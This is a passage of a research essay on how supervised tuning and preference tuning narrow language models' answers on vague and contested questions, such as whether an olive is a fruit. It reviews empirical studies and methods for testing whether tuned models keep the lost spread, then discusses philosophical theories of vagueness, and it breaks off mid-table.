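An early comparison of GPT-3 models suggested that RLHF is not the only cause of the narrowing. Users had noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave strangely uniform answers, such as 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100, and blamed RLHF. OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples, without RLHF. A forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. This model did not collapse to 97, and across four prompts, base models did not consistently have higher entropy than tuned ones.

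Four prompts about random numbers are weak evidence. OpenAI's interface also showed only the most likely tokens, so the post could give only a range for each entropy. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was far more repetitive than its predecessor when writing poems. Next-token entropy may not reflect this kind of repetition, since a model can word its stories in many ways and still end every one with a wedding. The post is better evidence that supervised tuning alone can narrow answers than that RLHF is harmless.

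Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this much more thoroughly by comparing 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested topics. For each prompt, they sampled 16 replies and measured how different the replies were in meaning, using the average distance between their sentence embeddings. The figures show the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

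| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest drop in diversity in both Think and Instruct, as it did in Parikh's one-word answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's greater loss to its data. Only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote its SFT replies, so Think learned to imitate a narrow range of answers. Instruct's SFT data came from a wider range of sources. Its SFT started from the version of Think that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This shows that SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two versions had different starting points.

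DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had few left. The DPO pairs for Think simply favoured a large model's answers over a small one's, so any narrowing there came from moving towards the larger model and can't have come from a majority of human raters overruling a minority.

The results for reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile with the theory. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so in principle nothing stops it from eliminating the less rewarded answers. Yet it slightly increased diversity in Think, and RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity. One reason may be that the rewards favoured particular answers on only some tasks. RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of their diversity, compared with 88% for those rewarded for working code. On school mathematics problems, where one answer is right, reinforcement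 learning reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. A reward that doesn't depend on whether olives are fruits might leave a model's judgment on that question largely unchanged.

RL-Zero's diversity came with lower accuracy. Its versions solved 50–61% of the school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Some of the variety that tuning removes consists of wrong answers. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained on one coding test, 57–64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions. Borderline cases have no such wrong answers to remove, so any narrowing on them is a real loss.

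Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out its reasoning made Think's answers more alike. When they made the model skip the reasoning, accuracy fell sharply on difficult tasks but diversity hardly changed, so the narrowing came from what the model had learned rather than from the format of its replies.

The sampling temperature may exaggerate the loss. Karouzos and colleagues sampled from every model at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. A low temperature narrows uneven distributions more than even ones. At 0.6, a 60–40 split becomes 66–34 and keeps 95% of its entropy, while a 90–10 split becomes 97–3 and keeps only 36%.

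A bigger difficulty for borderline cases is that opposite verdicts can be worded similarly. "An olive is a fruit" and "An olive is not a fruit" have similar embeddings, so a model that split evenly between them would appear to have very little diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also used a model trained on natural language inference to check whether replies contradicted each other. On questions about contested values, Think's embedding diversity fell by 78%, but its replies still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Instruct's replies no longer contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of views or inconsistency.

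## Testing whether a tuned model still holds the missing spread

Suppose a tuned model answers yes to the olive question 98.5% of the time. The information behind the base model's 60% may be lost, or the tuned model may still have it but not show it in its answers. One question can't settle which, but a list of questions can help. In this invented example, both tuned models are more certain than people:

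| Item | People: yes | Tuned model A: yes | Tuned model B: yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plum | 95% | 99.99% | 98.5% |
| Coconut | 80% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Olive | 60% | 77% | 98.5% |

Model A's log-odds are three times people's, so dividing them by 3 recovers people's 95%, 80% and 60%. The tuned model still has the information about which fruits divide people, but its ordinary answers understate the disagreement. Model B gives every item the same probability, so these answers don't distinguish an olive from a plum. The information may be lost, or it may show up elsewhere, such as in longer replies or in the network's internal activity.

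Researchers can test for this information in several ways, listed here roughly in order of the resources they require. If a test finds the information, the model had it, unless the test itself supplied it. A test can also miss information that the model holds in a form the test can't detect.

### Reading longer answers

The simplest test is to let the model write freely, because a forced yes-or-no answer leaves no room for "it depends". In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. They sampled five replies to each question and had GPT-4 sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's replies were also more consistent with each other and averaged 412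 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

To find out whether tuning had removed anything useful, Lake and colleagues compared a chat model's reply to each of 50 open-ended questions with five replies from a base model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base reply was and how much of its content the chat reply covered. Base replies with content that the chat reply lacked tended to be unhelpful. This suggests that tuning combines the views that a base model spreads over several replies into a single reply. Lake and colleagues use the term "Overton pluralism" for presenting the whole range of reasonable views in one reply.

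These models date from 2023, and larger or more heavily tuned ones may behave differently. GPT-4 made most of the judgments. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 turns a 60–40 split into 69–31, so the base model's spread was probably wider than the spread in the samples.

Lake and colleagues also gave the base model worked examples and a summary of the chat model's reply. The best of its five replies then resembled the chat model's almost as closely as the chat model's replies resembled each other. So the base model could already produce something like the tuned behaviour, but this doesn't show that the tuned model can still produce the base model's spread.

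A model could reply "both" whether people split 60–40 or 90–10, so the reply doesn't show how large the split is. With olives, the reply may not be about the split at all. A model that says olives are fruits to a botanist but not to a cook is describing an ambiguity in the word "fruit", and people who all have the everyday sense in mind could still disagree about olives.

A model might also answer "both" to anything that sounds debatable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs two measures:

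- Coverage is the share of the views people hold that the model's reply includes.
- Validity is the share of the views in the model's reply that people hold.

For the olive, "both" scores 1 for coverage and 1 for validity. None of the students judged an apartment to be a vehicle, so for that question "both" still has a coverage of 1 but a validity of only 0.5. Clear cases are therefore as useful here as in scoring token probabilities.

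Newer models' replies leave out many of the views people hold. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 1,208 Americans each gave their views on three of 60 questions about politics and values. They also voted on other people's statements and rated how well replies from eight tuned models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The models covered an average of 39% of the viewpoints on a question. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 17%, and pooling the best replies from all eight models scored 69%. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning removed the missing viewpoints.

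Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it. On gun control, for example, a reply that covered two of the six viewpoints, held by 61% and 5% of people, would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. But the weights come from the survey, so a high weighted score doesn't show that the model has any information about how many people hold each viewpoint.

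A balanced reply may also reflect a habit of writing rather than an undecided judgment. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five tuned models in several roles on questions that divide people. As answerers, the models could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable, and they were often neutral. As judges, they compared two short arguments for opposite answers and could declare a tie, but they took a side much more often than they did as answerers. In an initial test without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o usually took a side even as an answerer. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that tuning may only make models appear neutral.

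However, the instructions told the judges to consider qualities such as helpfulness and depth, so a judge could pick one argument because it was better written. Where Radharapu and colleagues had human answers, they also found that the more consistent judges' answers were further from people's. This was almost inevitable, because they had chosen questions on which no more than 70% of people agreed, and a judge that always picks the same side will be far from people's answers on such questions, whatever information it has.

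### Asking how people would split

Asking a model to forecast how people will answer can produce a percentage, which a balanced reply doesn't provide. In SimBench's tests, tuned models' forecasts were closer to people's answers than the models' token probabilities were, so a model with narrow token probabilities may still have information about a split. But on the contested items that Ni and colleagues used, the models they tested did worse on average than a constant guess of 50%.

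Ni and colleagues score forecasts in two ways, because either score alone can mislead. The first is the correlation between the variance of the forecasts and the variance of people's answers, which shows whether a model forecasts more disagreement on items where people disagree more. If a share p of people say yes, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. A forecast of 80% has the same variance as a true share of 20% (0.16), so a model could score well while forecasting the wrong majority. A model could also forecast half the true variance on every item and still have a perfect correlation. The second score, the distance between the forecast and the true share, reveals both mistakes.

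An accurate forecast shows that the tuned model has information about how people answer, but not where that information came from. The model may have read the survey's published results, or articles about whether olives are fruits. The request is also a hint, since researchers seldom ask how 100 people would split on something obvious. Using new items makes it less likely that the model has read about them, and including clear items would expose a model that forecasts a split for everything.

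### Varying the prompt

In Huang's formula, a change of wording can reverse a sharpened model's answer to a borderline case. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides data on this. The three researchers took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They and 13 language models each used a written codebook to label whether every text fitted a concept, such as negative campaigning or emotive rhetoric. The researchers were unanimous on 1,005 texts and split on 395. Some of the splits resemble borderline cases, such as whether a minister's polite praise of a colleague in parliament counts as emotive rhetoric.

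The models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues measured this disagreement with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most reliably, the impurity averaged 0.075 on unanimous texts and 0.250 on split ones. Two dissenters among 13 models would produce an impurity of about 0.250.

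Disagreement between models could arise even if each one had a rigid boundary in a slightly different place, so it says little about any single model. Nakamura and colleagues therefore tested seven open models in two further ways. They varied the prompt by including or leaving out each of six parts, such as the definition or the classification rules, which gives 2⁶ = 64 versions. Separately, they repeated one prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. The table gives the Gini impurity across the 64 prompts for the seven more reliable studies, and the share of texts in all 14 studies whose label changed at least once in ten runs:

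| Model | 64 prompts: unanimous texts | 64 prompts: split texts | Ten runs: unanimous texts | Ten runs: split texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 1% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 12% | 15% |

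Changing the prompt had more effect on split texts than on unanimous ones for every model except Mistral, the oldest. With repeated runs, only the first three models showed a significant difference. Gemma 3 27B, for example, treated split and unanimous texts differently across the 64 prompts, but repeated runs alone would not have revealed this. In those runs, its label changed on 2% of the split texts, which is what would happen if the less likely label had a probability of about 0.2% on every text. If it had chosen at random with 60–40 odds, more than 99% of the labels would have changed at least once.

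The true difference may be larger than the measured one. Three people can easily agree by chance, so some of the "unanimous" texts would probably divide a larger group.

Varying the prompt can show which cases are close to a model's boundary between yes and no, but it can't recover the percentage of people who say yes. The share of prompts that produce a yes depends on which prompts the researchers write, so there is no reason for it to equal 60% when 60% of people say yes.

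A case can also be unstable because the instructions are unclear, not only because the concept is vague. In one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear codebook. Agreement between the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the instructions. The study doesn't compare base and tuned versions of a model either, so it doesn't show how much of this instability remains after tuning.

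### Rescaling the temperature

If tuning only sharpened a model's probabilities, raising the temperature should undo the change. At a temperature of 3, model A's answers in the first table would match people's exactly. Model B would give 80% for all three fruits at that temperature. Its average distance from people would still fall from 0.20 to 0.12, although it has no information about which fruits are contested. A smaller distance after rescaling is therefore weak evidence that a model retained anything. A better test is whether the rescaled model still gives the plum a higher probability than the olive.

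Changing the temperature can't fix a model that ranks two answers in the wrong order. Temperature raises the ratio between the answers' probabilities to the power 1/T, so a ratio above 1 gets closer to 1 as T grows but never reaches it. Suppose a tuned model gives the olive 20% yes, while 60% of people say yes. The model's yes probability rises to 47% at T = 10 and 49.7% at T = 100, but no higher temperature brings it to 50%. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds before dividing them by T would correct a boundary shift that affects all items equally, but not a model that ranks the olive and the pumpkin in the wrong order.

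In Jo's tests on American opinion surveys, adjusting the temperature removed only half of the distance between a small tuned model's answers and people's, even with the best temperature for each question, chosen using people's answers. So at least half of the mismatch came from something other than too much or too little certainty, such as favouring the wrong answer. Jo didn't test the base version of the model, which may have had some of the same errors before tuning.

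On yes-or-no questions, choosing a separate temperature for each item can't test whether the model still holds information about how people split. As long as the model favours the majority's answer, some temperature will give that answer a 60% share, or any other share above 50%, so the match comes from fitting to the survey. A better test is to choose a single temperature using half the items and check it on the other half.

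### Reading internal activations

The remaining tests require access to the model's weights. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. These may distinguish cases for which the model gives the same final answer.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for people's judgments of how plausible an event is. They used four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and "with yesterday" inconceivable. They built a measure of the difference between two categories in four steps:

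1. Take pairs of sentences that differ only in category, such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and inside a sigh (inconceivable).
2. Run the model on each sentence, record the activations at the final full stop in one layer, and subtract one list from the other.
3. Average these differences over many pairs. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
4. For a new sentence, multiply its activations by this direction, number by number, and add up the products. The total shows how far the sentence lies towards one category or the other.

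Lepori and colleagues placed each sentence on three such directions, then fitted a regression that turned the three totals into the predicted share of people choosing each category. They always tested it on a sentence that they had left out of the fitting. In one dataset, people had judged whether events were possible. For Gemma 2 9B, the predictions included:

| "Someone is about to stay awake for …" | People: possible | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
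|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations placed the doubtful case between the two clear ones, while the probabilities the model gave the three sentences barely differed. Across all the datasets, the activations also predicted which sentences would divide people, as measured by entropy, better than the probabilities did. They outperformed randomly chosen directions too, so the result didn't come from fitting a regression to arbitrary numbers.

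The researchers derived the directions from their own category labels, not from how people's answers split. They did fit the regression to people's answers to other sentences, so that it could convert positions into percentages. But the regression used only three numbers per sentence, which limited how much it could memorise, and its training data excluded the answers to the sentence being tested. The information that staying awake for five days is a doubtful case must therefore have come from the model.

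This study doesn't compare base models with their tuned versions, but its method could be adapted to do so. Researchers could build a "fruit" direction in each version's activations from clear fruits and clear non-fruits, then measure where olives, coconuts and pumpkins fall along it. If the tuned model's activations predicted how people split on these items as well as the base model's did, while its token probabilities stayed near 0% or 100%, the tuned model would still hold the missing spread without expressing it in its output.

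If the result is positive, researchers should check whether a much simpler method like Word2Vec predicts the splits equally well, because the activations might reflect a simple fact about the word, such as how often it appears near "fruit". They should also check whether the model uses the information, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that adding their directions to the activations changes what a model writes, which suggests that the model uses them.

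If the activations don't predict how people split, the information might still be in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Retraining

The most resource-intensive test is to train the tuned model again to match how people's answers split. Jo trained the small Llama model on 70% of 1,506 survey questions, using cross-entropy between its probabilities and people's shares. On questions it hadn't seen, the average distance between the two fell to 0.13, compared with 0.17 with a single temperature.

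Retraining on one topic also helped with others. When Jo trained separate copies on eight topics and tested each on the rest, results improved for all but one combination of training and test topics. Training on questions about COVID-19, for example, particularly helped with questions about trust in institutions. The training may have uncovered information the model already had about trust, or taught it something about Americans that applies to both topics. However, it also lowered accuracy on almost all of the topics sampled from a general-knowledge test.

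The Spectrum Tuning method works on a larger scale. Sorensen and colleagues assembled over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, including opinions, ratings, random draws and collections of similar texts. Each training sequence begins with a description of the task, followed by examples in random order. The model learns by ordinary next-token prediction, but the loss counts only the outputs, such as a person's answers. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real outputs. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier examples to adjust to the particular person or source. A fifth of the sequences have no description, and in those the first output doesn't count towards the loss. Training makes only one pass through the data, which limits memorisation.

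Sorensen and colleagues normally start from a base model, but they also tried starting from the tuned version. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distributions, over three model families and seven test tasks from sources that weren't in the training data:

| Starting weights | Further training | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.083 |
| Tuned | None | 0.228 |
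| Base | Spectrum data, 38,800 sequences | 0.069 |
| Tuned | Spectrum data, 38,800 sequences | 0.069 |
| Base | Spectrum data, 3,900 sequences | 0.086 |
| Base | Tests of ability and knowledge, 3,900 sequences | 0.111 |

Models retrained on all the Spectrum data had the same average whether they started from base or tuned weights. But those that started from tuned weights were slightly worse at using examples to predict later answers, with a loss about 8% higher on multiple-choice tasks and 5% higher on free text.

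The last two rows support the earlier explanation of how supervised training narrows answers. Both runs used the same method and the same amount of data, but training on tests of ability and knowledge, which mostly have one right answer, left the models further from people than before. Divergence was also lower when only the first output counted (0.067) than when only the last did (0.103). The test tasks provide no examples, so they resemble predicting a first output.

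### Retained or relearned

The results on test sources separate from the new data suggest that the tuned models still had the information and did not relearn it from that data. If tuning had erased what a model learned in pretraining about, say, readers' interest in different books, 38,800 sequences on other subjects could hardly have restored it.

But an equal average divergence doesn't prove that the same information survived. Both models received the same data, much of it about people's opinions and preferences, so they could have learned the same new things about people. They could also have learned to be less certain, which alone would bring a sharpened model closer to most of the targets, just as rescaling helped model B. None of the seven tasks involves judging whether an item belongs to an everyday category. The result is good evidence that tuning does no lasting damage to a model's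 ability to match distributions, but weaker evidence that it preserves any particular split.

A cleaner experiment would retrain the tuned model only on coins, dice and urns with stated odds. Those data would teach it to match its token probabilities to known odds, but they contain nothing about people or fruit. Researchers would then ask about the plum, the coconut and the olive:

| Answers after retraining on coins and dice | What they would suggest |
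|---|---|
| 94%, 78% and 62% yes | The tuned model had kept the information about each fruit |
| About 80% yes for all three | Retraining only made the model less certain |
| Still above 98% for all three | The skill didn't carry over to categories, so the test is inconclusive |

The base model should go through the same retraining. If it then matched people's ordering of the fruits more closely than the tuned model did, the difference would estimate how much tuning had removed, or at least made harder to recover.

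Researchers could also train a model on how people's answers split, as long as they left out the whole category they planned to test. Training on furniture, tools and sports could teach the model how much people tend to disagree, but not that olives are more doubtful examples of fruit than plums. Researchers would then need to check how well the model's answers correlate with people's across the fruits, because the average distance between them can also shrink if the model just becomes less certain.

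Researchers could also measure how much retraining is needed. If the order of the fruits reappeared after a few hundred sequences, the training probably uncovered something already in the weights, whereas relearning would be more plausible if it took tens of thousands. To estimate how much a model can learn from the data alone, researchers could give the same training to an early pretraining checkpoint of an open model such as OLMo. The estimate would be rough because an early checkpoint is weaker in every respect.

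## What lost disagreement shows about vagueness

Suppose every test for hidden information came back negative, and a tuned model really had lost the base model's 60–40 split on olives. It would be natural to conclude that tuning had removed something the model had learned about vagueness. The argument would be:

1. People split over whether an olive is a fruit.
2. They split because "fruit" is vague.
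3. The base model's probabilities tracked the split.
4. Tuning removed the spread from those probabilities.
5. So tuning removed information about the vagueness of "fruit".

Any of the first four claims could be false. Even if all four are true, whether the conclusion follows depends partly on what vagueness is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### A split without vagueness

A survey can create disagreement by making people who would rather say "sort of" answer yes or no, as happened to some people when psychologists asked whether chess is a sport. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that in 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel wrote that the question of whether some grains make a heap is "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer".

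People also disagree about questions that involve no vagueness. In a crowd, some will say that 91 is a prime number, although "prime" has no borderline cases and 91 is 7 × 13. People disagree about whether the voting age should be 16 because their values differ, even though the number is exact. A base model could learn both disagreements from what people write. If tuning led a model to say confidently that 91 is not prime, its answers would vary less, but they would also be more accurate.

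Even when a concept is vague, the same split can come from very different groups of people. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score how much people disagree about whether a rule allows a case. Each person says whether the rule permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Averaging the first answer with the opposite of the second gives x, which they treat as the probability that this person would rule in favour. The score is

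4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/n) Σ x(1 − x) + 4s²

where n is the number of people, x̄ is their average and s² is the variance between them. The first term on the right measures how undecided each person is, and the second measures how much people differ from one another. For the olive, three invented groups of 100 people would score as follows:

| Group | Indecision within people | Differences between people | Total |
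|---|---|---|---|
| 60 certain it is a fruit, 40 certain it isn't | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Everyone 60% inclined to say yes | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Everyone exactly undecided | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two groups would both split about 60–40 in a survey, so a model could match that split without showing whether individuals were undecided.

### What the base model tracked and what tuning removed

More spread in a model's answers doesn't always mean more information about vagueness. A base model's 60% for the olive may be little more than a flat guess, or may reflect doubt about whether the text is a botany quiz or a recipe. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku, a tuned model, turns vague intensity words into numbers. The model kept the broad differences in strength but merged the finer ones. Raising the temperature made its answers more varied but didn't restore a clear scale.

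The claim that tuning removed the spread also still lacks direct evidence for category judgments. A model trained on fixed labels can still give graded answers. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) tested RoBERTa after fine-tuning on inference labels. Given that it was 70 degrees in the living room, the model assigned a probability of 0.93 to the room being cool, 0.90 to it being warm and 0.71 to it being hot. These scores are noisy, and RoBERTa is not an assistant, but the model did not limit the temperature to a single category.

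### Vagueness without a split

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, observes that we don't want to say yes or no when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". We may also decline to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but that is because we lack a fact. Dorr argues that someone who knew every relevant fact about the glass would still be reluctant to answer. If 100 people all replied "sort of", their answers would have an entropy of 0, but "pretty full" would be just as vague as before.

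Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition of vagueness can apply to a single speaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, a proposition is vague when the speaker's own "habits of language were indeterminate" about which situations it rules out.

In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1994) notes that competent people may all hesitate over a borderline case, but may also reach different verdicts. He considers this freedom "of the very essence of vagueness". If everyone agreed that a colour lay between red and orange, they could name it, and could then permissibly disagree about where it began.

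Wright's claim is about the disagreement a concept permits, but a survey measures the disagreement that occurs. A hundred people might all call an olive a fruit out of habit, even though any of them could have said otherwise without misusing the word. A model that stopped reproducing a split in survey answers would have lost information about how people answer, which is only indirect evidence of what the concept permits.

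### What a split means on each theory

Philosophers developed the main theories of vagueness partly to solve the sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

Epistemicists reply that some exact number of grains separates heaps from non-heaps. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, holds that a statement about a borderline case "is true or false, and we cannot know which". Either the 60 people who call the olive a fruit are right or the other 40 are, but nobody can find out which. Williamson argues that knowledge requires a reliable method, and people can't reliably judge cases that differ too slightly for them to notice. On this view, a tuned model that answers yes 99% of the time might be right, but its confidence is unjustified.

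Why believe in a hidden boundary? Wright reconstructs one of Williamson's arguments, which runs as follows for a patch of colour:

1. Suppose that the patch is borderline, and that this means neither "it is red" nor "it is not red" is true.
2. "It is red" is true exactly when the patch is red. The sentence isn't true, so the patch is not red.
3. "It is not red" is true exactly when the patch is not red. That sentence isn't true either, so it is not the case that the patch is not red.
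4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition must be false.

Someone who believes in truth-value gaps can object to steps 2 and 3. If "it is red" has no truth value, then the claim that it is true is false, so the two claims don't always have the same status. Wright thinks this reply may work, but he prefers to reject the starting point. In his view, calling the patch borderline doesn't rule out either answer.

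Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975, does allow statements that are neither true nor false. It considers several ways to make a vague word exact and counts a statement as true only if it holds under all of them. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, illustrate this with three cut-offs for "tall": 177, 180 and 182 cm. It is true that a man of 185 cm is tall, because he passes all three, and false that a man of 170 cm is, because he passes none. A man of 179 cm passes only one, so the statement that he is tall is neither true nor false. Wright points out that on this kind of view, both "yes" and "no" are mistaken answers to a borderline case. Tuning would then replace a mixture of two mistaken answers with one of them, although the mixture might still have helped researchers find the borderline cases.

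In a related theory, subvaluationism, a statement is true if it holds under at least one cut-off. The 179 cm man is then both tall and not tall, so either verdict is true but incomplete.

Degree theories allow a statement to be partly true. "An olive is a fruit" might be true to degree 0.6, which would make a confident yes an overstatement. This degree can differ from the share of people who say yes. If everyone thought the statement was 0.6 true and rounded up, everyone would say yes.

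It isn't a probability either. Emerson notes that the two are hard to tell apart for a single concept but behave differently in longer sentences. Wright, in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, imagines a metal cube on the border between red and orange and also between warm and hot. If "orange" and "warm" each have a value of 0.5, and the two are independent, the theories give:

| Sentence | Degree of truth (usual fuzzy rule) | Probability |
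|---|---|---|
| The cube is orange and warm | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The cube is orange and not orange | 0.5 | 0 |

Fuzzy logic usually gives a conjunction the lower of its two parts' values, whereas the probability that two independent statements are both true is the product of their probabilities. Wright expects people to accept "orange and warm" about as readily as either part alone. Researchers could test base and tuned models on such sentences to see which pattern their answers follow.

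On another group of accounts, competent speakers may answer either yes or no in a borderline case. Wright argues that either answer, if sincere, is always permissible and never required. According to Ripley's *Contradictions at the borders* (2011), Stewart Shapiro holds that a speaker may competently assert a borderline statement or its negation, but not a contradiction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, citing Diana Raffman's work on permissible disagreement, explains that people can set different criteria and thresholds for the same word. On these accounts, neither side of the olive split is mistaken, and the tuned model's yes is permissible.

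Wright describes an imaginary speaker, Hugh, who resembles a tuned model. Hugh is completely certain of every opinion he forms. In borderline cases he sometimes hesitates, or reverses an earlier verdict and calls it "completely wrong". His judgments otherwise follow the normal pattern, and Wright sees no reason to deny that he understands the concepts. A sharpened model has Hugh's certainty but would rarely reverse its verdicts. It may still be competent, but its consistent certainty makes it a poor substitute for a population whose members disagree.

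| Theory | What the olive split means | What a confident yes is |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | People are ignorant of where a sharp boundary lies | A guess at a hidden fact |
| Supervaluationism | People choose between two answers that are both untrue | A mistake |
| Subvaluationism | Each side gives one of two true answers | True but incomplete |
| Degree theories | People turn a partial truth into a yes or no | An overstatement |
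| Wright, Shapiro and Raffman | Competent people use a freedom that the concept allows | A permissible choice |

### Experiments on borderline judgments

Experiments can test these theories only with added assumptions about how people turn their understanding of a word into an answer. *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) reports questionnaire studies of 652 Italian students. Some students gave the smallest height that makes it true to say a man is tall, and others gave the greatest height that makes it false. In the first study, these heights averaged 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, a gap of about 11 cm.

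Supervaluationism predicts such a gap, whereas subvaluationism predicts an overlap. But Bonini and colleagues favoured an epistemic explanation, in which people think "tall" has a sharp boundary, are unsure where it lies, and would rather leave out a tall man than wrongly include a short one. In *Vagueness, logic and use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011) identified several problems with the method, and their revised experiments did not show the same results.

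Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up and asked whether four statements about each were true. The answers for the man of 5′11″, or about 180 cm, were:

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

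Few students chose "can't tell", although Alxatib and Pelletier argue that people who didn't know where a sharp boundary lay and wanted to avoid mistakes should have chosen it often. They also point out that more students rejected "he is tall" (44.7%) than accepted "he is not tall" (25.0%), as a gap theory predicts.

A general preference for "false" might explain that second result. With "can't tell" answers left out, the earlier formula for answer bias gives −0.48 for this man and −0.57 for the man of 5′4″, whom nearly everyone considered not tall. The bias therefore may not be specific to borderline cases, although the −0.57 figure depends on the answers of only a few students.

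A preference for "false" can't explain why 34 students accepted "tall and not tall", including 11 who had rejected both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". Fine had rejected such contradictions, writing, "Surely P ∧ ¬P is false even though P is indefinite". Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people normally take "tall" to mean tall under every cut-off, but switch to a looser sense for "tall and not tall" because nobody could be both in the strict sense. In the looser sense, the man is tall under some cut-offs and not others.

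Ripley showed 149 students seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the shapes closer together in each successive pair. The students rated their agreement with a statement such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Average agreement was just above 2 for the first and last pairs and peaked at 4.1 in between. This looks like good evidence for a degree theory, on which a contradiction can be at most half true.

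But the students differed in which pair they rated highest, which the average doesn't show. Their highest ratings averaged 5.3, and more than half gave at least one pair a 6 or 7. Ripley thinks the most plausible explanations are that people apply two standards of "near" within one sentence or that the contradictions are actually true. He notes that if they are true, it is puzzling that agreement wasn't even higher. Another 14 students gave every pair a 1, as someone who thinks contradictions are never true would.

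These results don't settle which theory is right, but they show how little we learn from a single yes-or-no question. A model could match the 46% of people who called the man tall and still reject "tall and not tall" every time. Also testing the base and tuned models on the compound statements would show whether tuning changed the treatment of borderline cases, even if answers to "is he tall?" stayed the same.

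### Having a spread and reporting vagueness

*Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016) distinguishes learning that a woman named Ethel is borderline short from learning that it is unknown whether she is short. The first places her height between short and not short, while the second reveals nothing about her height. "This is borderline" can therefore be an informative answer even if a model always gives it for the same case.

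Five invented models show how spread and information about vagueness can come apart:

| Model | Plum | Olive | Carrot | Entropy on the olive | What one answer about the olive tells a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
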